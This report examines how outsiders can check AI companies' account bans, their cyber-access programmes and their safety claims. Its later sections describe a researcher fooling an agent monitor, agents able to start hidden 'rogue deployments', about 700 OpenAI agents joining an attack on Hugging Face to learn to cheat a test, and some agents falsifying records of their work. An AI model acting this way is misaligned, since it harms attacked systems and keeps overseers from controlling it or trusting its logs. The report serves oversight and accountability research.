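People won't always agree on whether a user broke a rule, particularly when the request is ambiguous, such as asking a model to find weaknesses in code. Two people should judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements, and the reviewer should publish how often the first two disagreed. If 3% of bans were judged wrong by both people and 7% by at least one, the reviewer should publish both figures.

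The percentage of cases on which reviewers agree can look impressive even when they are mostly guessing. If each approves 95% of bans at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of cases by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Agreement on 92% of cases is then hardly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this, is

(0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce.

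Two reviewers also sometimes make the same mistake. If both wrongly reject the same 2% of correct bans, a sample of 1,000 correct bans will appear to contain about 20 errors, so it could not confirm an error rate as low as 0.37%. The reviewers' own error rate can be measured by mixing in cases that specialists have already settled, without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

Sometimes the problem is an unclear rule. The Medicare watchdog found that official guidance wasn't detailed enough to settle whether insurers could refuse treatment under their own stricter medical criteria. A reviewer of an AI company should likewise count cases involving unclear rules separately, because the company can fix those by rewriting the rule, whereas retraining its staff would do little good.

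### What to publish and what to show only a reviewer

Much of the minimum dataset could be public. Totals by ground, appeal results, notice rates, the distribution of waiting times and the number of open cases contain no conversations and don't reveal detection thresholds. Companies can combine very small groups, such as three people in one country who applied for access to a cyber model, to avoid identifying anyone. They may also need broad categories for weapons, so that attackers can't see which techniques get them caught.

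Even records of individual decisions can sometimes be public. Trujillo and colleagues downloaded 630 million records, covering half a year, from the EU's database. Each describes a moderation decision without personal information or a direct link to the user or the content. AI companies could publish similar records showing the ground for each decision, the month, whether software made it, and the result of any appeal. Exact times and unusual combinations of details would need more care, because someone who already knew about a ban might recognise it from them.

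Only a confidential reviewer should see the conversations, classifier scores, thresholds, staff notes and details of access applications. Removing a name from a chat isn't enough to protect the user, who may have mentioned an employer, an illness or a family dispute. Reviewers can read the sampled files on a closed system that prevents copying, with names and contact details hidden unless the case depends on them. Sampling 1,000 files also exposes far fewer people than handing over every file.

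The reviewer can then publish the estimated error rates with their margins of error, the sampling method, the rate of disagreement and short descriptions of typical mistakes. The HHS Office of Inspector General has done much of this with medical records, which are at least as private as most conversations with a chatbot. Its doctors read patients' records, and it published the error rates with detailed descriptions of the wrongly refused requests.

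## Contested decisions and outside appeals

Without a random sample of case files, outsiders hear about doubtful decisions mostly from the people those decisions went against. Many of these disputes come from security work, because someone who asks for help breaking into a computer may be the person defending it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates on the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a programme through which defenders can apply to use models that refuse less, by showing who they are and what they do. The companies can later withdraw that access, even from someone who has come to depend on it.

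### Two programmes for security work

OpenAI has renamed its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra. Daybreak Red requires a separate approval and reduces refusals on Astra as well. It also makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that is more permissive about security work. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval.

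An individual needs an eligible paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a small sign-in device that a thief can't copy over the internet. Organisations go through a separate process. In an overview from the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI told applicants that it might ask about their security capabilities and planned work. It also weighed their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion so broad that a rejected applicant would struggle to show that OpenAI had misapplied it. OpenAI gives no turnaround time. It says that the identity check may be quick, but that access depends on the rest of its review.

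Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Individuals can apply only for Defense. Applicants fill out one form with their identity details, a description of their security work and a declaration about their security controls. Anthropic then places them in the highest tier they qualify for. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new organisation for the Specialized tier. An outside appeals body would have trouble reviewing those cases because it would need the government's reasons as well as Anthropic's.

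Anthropic's help pages have given two turnaround times, and the longer one is current. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gave a target of two business days for emailing a decision. That guide covered only Opus and Sonnet models, and in October 2026 Anthropic described this arrangement as the previous one. Anthropic now aims to send either a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. The new target is more than three times as long, and it is also easier to meet because Anthropic can ask for more information instead of deciding.

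Anthropic also used to tell applicants more about appeals. The older guide offered an appeal form and said that Anthropic expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". The October guide mentions neither, though the form may still exist. It lists general reasons for a refusal, such as doubts about who an applicant is, or customers that are mainly military or intelligence agencies. It also says Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access it has granted, but doesn't explain how a user could contest that.

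OpenAI has become slightly more flexible. In an undated reply, its support staff told one user that verification "does not support retries or appeals", but applicants can now try again if the verification page offers another attempt. People who lost access over a lapsed plan or a security setting can fix the problem and reapply. There still seems to be no effective appeal. Support staff can't override a verification decision or explain which check an applicant failed, and OpenAI's help page doesn't name anyone else who can. Approved users can ask support staff to look into a blocked request that was clearly defensive.

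### Users who couldn't get in

The support reply comes from a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The user who started it claimed to do security research for a large company and to belong to Anthropic's programme already. They passed the document check run by Persona, an identity verification company, but OpenAI then told them, "Your identity couldn’t be verified or your account is ineligible at this time." OpenAI told them to contact support if they thought this was a mistake, but support said it could do nothing. The user suspected a bug because the website kept showing an option to retry instead of a notice that OpenAI had refused them. They tried four or five times with the same result. A colleague on the same team had got in after a few attempts on different devices.

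In another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user described losing access on July 7, 2026, because their paid plan had lapsed. OpenAI told them by email that they could restore the plan and request access again. They did, using identity documents OpenAI had accepted before, but got the same message as the user in the first thread. Several others reported similar failures. One, a Russian citizen born in Estonia, had bought a €94 security key but couldn't get the system to accept a photo of an Estonian residence permit. Another wanted to check their own code for weaknesses and had begun to worry that asking ChatGPT about security at all would get their account banned.

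Nobody has verified these stories, and even if they are all true, OpenAI may have been right to refuse some of these people. It has tightened its requirements for individuals, so a person who qualified once may not qualify again with the same documents. The message can mean either that OpenAI couldn't confirm the user's identity or that the account didn't meet its rules, so the user doesn't know what to fix, and a reader of the thread can't tell whether OpenAI made a mistake.

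OpenAI has acknowledged an error in one batch of revocations. It says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. "This was our error," it adds, apologizing for the disruption. This admission is stronger evidence than a complaint, because OpenAI had no interest in inventing it. But OpenAI doesn't make clear what the error was. The fault may have shut out people who qualified, or it may have let in people whom OpenAI hadn't properly checked, in which case removing them was the correction. The second reading fits better, because OpenAI told users to apply again under its current rules, with no guarantee of approval, instead of restoring their access. Either way, the users lost access through no fault of their own. OpenAI doesn't say when this happened, how many accounts it affected or how many people got back in.

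Neither company's programme pages give the number of applications, approvals, refusals or revocations, so a dozen complaints could mean that OpenAI wrongly refuses one applicant in 20 or one in 20,000. People who are approved in five minutes rarely post about it. Several complainants praised Anthropic's programme as quick and easy, but they were writing on OpenAI's forum, where people rejected by Anthropic had little reason to post.

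The threads are most useful where OpenAI's documentation supports them. Users complained that support staff had no power to look into a refusal, and OpenAI's help page confirms this. This is a weakness in the process even if every refusal so far was correct, because anyone OpenAI wrongly refuses would have nobody to ask for a review.

To settle whether OpenAI was right about a particular applicant, someone would need to see the result of the identity check, the account's history and the rule OpenAI applied. Neither programme's help pages offer applicants an outside reviewer who could do this, though some social media users have one.

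### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a ban

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people post on its platforms, and the Board has taken cases since 2020. It didn't rule on a permanent ban until June 4, 2026, when it published *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*.

The case concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Two of his posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta didn't review them promptly, and the journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed a different post that insulted her but missed the threats. After the second, it found the threats and banned the user, although he was just short of the number of strikes, or recorded violations, that triggers an automatic ban.

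The Board agreed with the ban and with the removal of all five posts that Meta had sent it, but it was much more critical of the process. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, but these restrictions only stopped the user from broadcasting live. On Instagram, Meta had no penalty between that and a permanent ban. Two of its public pages gave different numbers of strikes, five and ten, for the same 30-day restriction. Staff deciding whether a threat justified an immediate ban had only very broad factors to guide them, such as the user's "behavior and recent activity", so two reviewers could easily reach different decisions on the same facts.

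A reversal rate would not capture any of this. The case would count as a success for Meta, even though Meta had left credible threats online until the victim used her personal contacts. The Board found the delay because it heard from the journalist and could question Meta, which answered all its questions. The banned user made no statement.

Meta also chose the case. Under the Board's current rules, users can't appeal disabled accounts to it, though board members say they have received "innumerable" complaints from people who want to. More than 750 public comments on this case met the Board's terms. Many commenters said that Meta had never explained their ban or had rejected their appeal within moments. Many also said that Meta had banned them for posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted none. The Board calls many of these accounts anecdotal, and it couldn't check each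 one. But a company that picks which ban to send for review is unlikely to pick one like these, so the Board's agreement with Meta here is very weak evidence about Meta's other bans.

Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual cases, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations, but it can decline them. The June ruling was a pilot and made no formal recommendations, only setting out principles for social media companies in general. The Board expects to make recommendations in later cases about accounts. If the Board had rejected the ban, Meta would presumably have had to restore one account, and the people who wrote the 750 comments would have gained nothing directly.

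### Who wins at Europe's dispute bodies

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users in the EU take a dispute with an online platform to a certified outside body, so they don't have to wait for Meta to refer their case. Eder, Russo and colleagues' *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* counts nine of these bodies in eight countries. Platforms pay for the process, and most users pay nothing. The act limits the process to 90 days. Platforms have to engage with the bodies in good faith, but the rulings aren't binding.

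One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. In the year to March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes and found about 12,400 of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). For each eligible dispute, the centre asks the platform for the material behind its decision. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. Without such a rule, a platform could win by staying silent. But a default ruling is not evidence that the platform was wrong, because nobody at the centre has reviewed the platform's decision.

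Users won 9,092 of the centre's 10,285 decisions, or 88%. Of those wins, 7,378 were defaults, which the centre decided without seeing the material. In the other 2,907 decisions, the centre saw the material and disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

| What the user challenged | Decided after seeing the material | Platform overturned in those cases | Won by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
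| The removal of a post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| A decision to leave a post up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

The centre's first report had the same problem. Users won more than three-quarters of the decisions, but RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, pointed out that only about a third of those wins followed a review of the material. So the centre reviewed the material and disagreed with the platform in roughly a quarter of all decisions.

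Even the 59% comes mostly from cases about posts that platforms left up after someone had reported them, and has little to do with bans. Campaign groups sent in many of these cases. Three organisations that work against hate speech account for more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. They presumably knew the rules well and reported posts they expected to win on.

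The centre saw the material in less than 3% of more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. The true share of wrong suspensions among these disputes could be anywhere from about 1%, if the platforms were right in every case where they sent nothing, to about 98%, if they were wrong in all of them. The 35% rate in the disputes where the centre saw the material is a fair guess for the rest only if those disputes were typical. There is good reason to doubt that they were, because a platform that suspects it made a mistake has less reason to search for the evidence.

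Some platforms told the centre that they couldn't find the material, although users had supplied all the details that the platforms had agreed were enough. Others sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Meta provided the relevant material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram.

A user who wins may still get nothing. The centre knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms acted on its rulings for the three campaign groups. In the other cases, the platforms rejected the ruling or didn't answer. TikTok did follow the centre's ruling for a Romanian user it had suspended over alleged hate speech.

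User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks what happens after its rulings more closely. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched its ruling in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and less than 7% of Meta cases. Some of the article's writers work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's success, but these results hardly make it look successful. The results also show that the two companies treat the duty to act in good faith very differently. Meta has to obey the Oversight Board when it rules on a case, but it can ignore User Rights with little apparent consequence.

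### Why these rates don't apply to AI bans

The 35% rate for suspended accounts can't be used to estimate how many of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in half a year were banned wrongly. Rates differ between kinds of dispute even at the Appeals Centre, where the same organisation judges much the same platforms. When platforms removed posts, the centre overturned 43% of decisions about harassment and 65% of those about restricted goods. An AI company has different users, rules and evidence. Dispute bodies also see only the cases that people choose to bring, so their rates would be a poor guide to all bans even on social media.

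The decisions are different too. The Appeals Centre usually compares one post with a published rule. An AI company may have banned a user for a pattern across hundreds of private conversations, none of which would look alarming alone. An applicant to Daybreak or Anthropic's programme may have broken no rule, and the company has to predict how they will use the model. Two careful people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the risk was acceptable.

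Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If a dispute body wrongly restores a rude post, some people will see it. If it wrongly restores access to a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, an attacker may use the model on a hospital. A reasonable reviewer would therefore give the AI company more benefit of the doubt and overturn fewer of its decisions, even if its staff were as careless as a platform's.

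European law doesn't yet offer most banned chatbot users an outside dispute body. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and ChatGPT must meet the resulting duties by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Reddit and Roblox became very large online platforms on the same day. The right to an outside dispute body applies to online platforms rather than search engines, so a user who loses an account over a private chat with ChatGPT probably can't rely on it.

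### What AI companies could borrow

The procedures are more useful to AI companies than the percentages. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users promptly about any penalty, in a language they understand, and to say which rule the user broke. Users should also learn whether software or a government request played a part. This information should stay available after a ban, when the user can no longer log in as usual. OpenAI already does some of this when it revokes access to Daybreak. The July email gave a lapsed plan as the reason, so the user at least knew what to try.

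Refused applicants get much less. OpenAI is right to worry about explaining its checks, because a detailed answer could help someone with a forged passport make a better one. But it could tell applicants whether it couldn't read their document or their account didn't meet its requirements, without revealing how it detects forgeries. In the riskiest cases, it could give the applicant a broad category of reason and show the full reason only to a reviewer. Anthropic already publishes general reasons for refusing organisations, so telling each refused organisation which reason applied would be a fairly small step.

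AI companies shouldn't adopt all of the Board's principles. The Board wants platforms to publish how many violations lead to each penalty, including a permanent ban. That makes sense for nudity or insults, where a warning may teach people the rules. But for requests about weapons, attackers could use the published number to work out how many violations they could commit before being banned.

Appeals need a reviewer who can reach a different answer. The Board says an appeal isn't effective if the company runs the decision through the same automated process again, and it wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing. The user in the first forum thread had a plausible explanation: they had accidentally applied as an organisation before applying as an individual. Someone with access to the account could probably have checked this in a few minutes.

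An outside body can sometimes prompt that check without issuing a ruling. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. The platform corrected its decision at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. The share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another, so the result depends heavily on whether anyone at the company reads the explanation. Still, this is probably the easiest part of the European system to copy, and the company doesn't have to show any conversations to an outsider.

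Deadlines would have to be shorter than Europe's. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average, which is too long for a security researcher with a flaw to fix. A company could decide an ordinary appeal within a week or two, and the outside body could have a few more weeks for cases that need its review. Only a decision sent to the user should count as meeting the deadline, since a company could otherwise meet it by asking for more information on the last day.

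Outside appeals work only if the reviewer can see the file. AI companies should find it easier to supply than the platforms do, at least for security work. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse (some organisations are exempt), so it should normally have the conversations that led to a revocation. For a refused application, the file would contain the form, the results of the identity check and the reviewer's notes. If a contractor checks the documents, its contract with the company would have to let the appeals body see the result.

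It is harder to decide what should happen when the company sends nothing. Ruling for the user by default is reasonable in a dispute over a deleted photo, but it could be dangerous in a dispute over access to a model for writing attacks, because a company that lost some paperwork might have to let an attacker in. It would be safer to have staff who had no part in the first decision make a new one within a few days. An established user could meanwhile keep access to a less dangerous tier.

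The company would also need a reason to cooperate. Appeals Centre Europe says platforms are legally obliged to send it the material behind suspensions, and it publishes how rarely Meta does so. Yet it reports that the share of cases in which platforms send material has stopped rising. A duty to hand over the file would need a penalty for each file withheld and a regulator willing to impose it.

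## Reviews by outsiders with inside access

An appeals body sees only the files a company sends it. Since 2025, a few research organisations have seen much more, including unpublished reports, internal models and raw logs, and some have worked in the companies' offices. They mostly studied whether AI models could cause a catastrophe or escape their developers' control. METR did most of this work, mainly at Anthropic and OpenAI.

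### Four levels of assurance

How far to trust such a review depends on what the reviewers saw and how much of the company's account they accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; models the company doesn't mention; any deliberate concealment |
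| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and of decisions; interviews in several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
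| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections; several independently chosen teams | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most right now. A level 1 auditor largely accepts the company's account of itself, while a level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model being examined is the one the public uses. These checks can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they probably can't catch a company that lies well.

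Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Either level could cost several million dollars a year, and at level 3 someone other than the company would have to pay.

The higher levels also cover more of the company, because auditors can assess one part correctly and still misjudge the overall danger. For example, a company's public chatbot may have excellent filters while its staff use an internal version with wider permissions and weaker controls. The filters also won't help if someone steals the model and runs it without them.

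Grading a real review takes some judgement. A reviewer may get level 2 documents but have no way to check them, which leaves the conclusion at level 1.

### Checking the company's own argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts of both the public and unredacted versions of the report, so METR could judge what ordinary readers were missing. METR agreed with the overall assessment but warned that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review, which places the exercise at about level 1.

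METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports. In March 2026, it examined the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

A review in May was much harsher. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI taking over the work of AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and its own earlier research had shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

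METR could reach this verdict without finding a false statement by Anthropic, because the report's conclusion wouldn't have followed even if every number in it were correct. A reader with enough expertise and time might have noticed some of these weaknesses in the public version, but few members of the public have either.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, was a lighter review based only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not alter their conclusions.

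A veto makes the published record harder to interpret even if the company never uses it, because readers can't tell whether any reviews were blocked. If a company vetoed the one harsh review out of five, readers would see four mild reviews and no sign of the fifth.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined what AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have done between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they write before answering. The companies also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored their agents.

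METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected agents to become substantially better at this within months.

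Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, whereas a model has to do most of its hard thinking in written reasoning that monitors can read. METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the notes, and therefore that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

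The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could redact or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

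A company could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its unpublished information. METR had already written each company a private report by then. So a company could have read METR's findings about itself, disliked them and withdrawn, and the published report would have named only the companies that stayed. The finding is therefore good evidence about the four participants, but it provides very little evidence about how many AI companies could pass the same examination.

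This review falls between levels 1 and 2. METR tested the internal models itself but relied on the companies for much of its information about their monitoring.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. They were supposed to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI asked them back twice to look at more data, and they spent six days there in total.

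They charged no fee, but METR estimates that they used about $400,000 worth of free API credits for OpenAI's models. The computing alone cost about what Brundage and colleagues expect for an entire level 1 audit.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates they covered. The questions concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement ruled out everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were any good. The review could therefore show a good deal about the agents, but not whether OpenAI had handled the incident well.

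The researchers' experience shows why reviewers should have a say in choosing the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing the total to about 1,300.

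They then tested whether this set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the set contained only a little over 90% of the activity.

Three people couldn't read all this in six days, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

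GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, so the reviewers relied on one of the models they were investigating. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. METR says the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. A rival company's model would have been more independent, but using one would have required OpenAI to let its transcripts leave its systems. The reviewers also couldn't question the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

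The reviewers found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, mainly because they hoped to learn how to cheat on the test. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsified records of what the agent had done. The ones the reviewers found were obvious trials, but a more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. Reviewers of AI agents therefore can't assume the logs are accurate, even when the company has handed them over honestly.

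OpenAI could redact any unpublished information but had agreed in advance that METR could describe the scope and terms of its review. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 quotations of the agents' raw reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. METR states that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

This was a level 1 review in length and scope, but it used some level 2 evidence, such as raw logs and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

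### The causes that nobody examined

METR had published a plan in July for investigations of this kind, and three of its questions fell outside the agreement with OpenAI: whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose during training. Air accident investigators likewise look for the cause of a crash as well as the sequence of events.

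The dates OpenAI chose may have excluded the answers. The investigation went back only to June 26, but the company had disclosed that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. One OpenAI researcher also told the reviewers that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain why so many agents took requests from one another, but the reviewers weren't allowed to pursue it.

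A company that doesn't know why its model misbehaved may fix the wrong problem. For example, training the model until the bad behaviour stops appearing in tests could teach it to behave well only when it expects to be caught. METR's current proposal for assessing the risk of losing control of AI would have outsiders study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of a worse problem.

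### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The deepest review so far took place at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's development of better AI. If the speedup is large, models may improve faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards.

METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That came to about 28 person-weeks, more than seven times as much as the investigation at OpenAI. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It again took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

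METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

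When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Two of its possible explanations for the difference were that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain.

Readers can't check how METR reached its conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, especially from a company that says the whole industry is moving too fast, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same one. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted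 material, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about the same subject in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

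*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version of the August report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

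Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But few readers would have guessed from that sentence how close the estimate was to 2, or that Anthropic had doubts about which side of the line it was on. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out.

Of these reviews, this one came closest to level 2 in access, but only on one question. METR did not audit Anthropic's security, its safeguards against misuse or its release decisions as a whole.

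### What "employee-like access" means in practice

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his pledge on September 12.

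Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving such access. Six METR employees had company equipment, desks and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can redact only certain categories of sensitive information, but it decides what belongs in them. METR described broader terms for its November assessment, under which Anthropic could redact any unpublished information.

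OpenAI's pilots have led to complaints. Apollo Research planned to send six researchers to the company for a four-month pilot to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly act against users and whether its safeguards would detect this. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo called the terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation, and that its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another organisation, Nightingale, said that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

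Transluce, a research organisation that has also worked inside OpenAI, said its pilot did not offer access comparable to an employee's. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, has worked there too, but no findings from its pilot are publicly known.

OpenAI responds that Apollo will get access to models, training records and monitoring information, along with computing power and help from staff. This doesn't contradict Apollo's complaint, because OpenAI could supply all of this for one stage of one model's training and nothing about the rest. If all six researchers worked full time for four months, they would do more than three times as much work as METR did at Anthropic, but they might see much less of the company.

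The problem is partly that the promise is vague, since employees of AI companies don't all see the same things. A new engineer may know about only one project, while a member of the risk assessment team may read reports from every department. Anthropic at least named the team whose access METR's would resemble. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by December 31, and the same vagueness could affect those auditors.

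EconoTimes is a small outlet, and Apollo hasn't finished its work, so the pilot may turn out better than these complaints suggest. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's final report, but the evaluators may publicly describe any limits they run into. This is valuable because readers can take those limits into account. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors count a refusal of access against a company that has no good reason for it, as financial auditors can.

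### More access, more redaction

The terms of the five reviews with the best-documented conditions differ a good deal.

| Review | Time and access | What the company could do | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment risk at Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Veto or redact; it did neither | 1 |
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and unpublished information, covering one month | Redact, or leave silently | Between 1 and 2 |
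| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Set the dates and redact | 1, with some level 2 evidence |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | 11 weeks, interviews and internal data | Redact; it removed most of the key evidence | 2, on one question |
| Apollo at OpenAI, unfinished | Four months planned, scope disputed | Limit the scope and redact | Too early to grade |

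Anthropic had the most power over the October review but removed nothing from it. It removed a good deal from the November assessment, even though the terms it announced gave it no right to veto that one. A company has little to cut from a review if the reviewer saw few secrets. But a reviewer who sees everything may base conclusions on material the public can't read, so deeper access can make those conclusions harder for anyone else to check.

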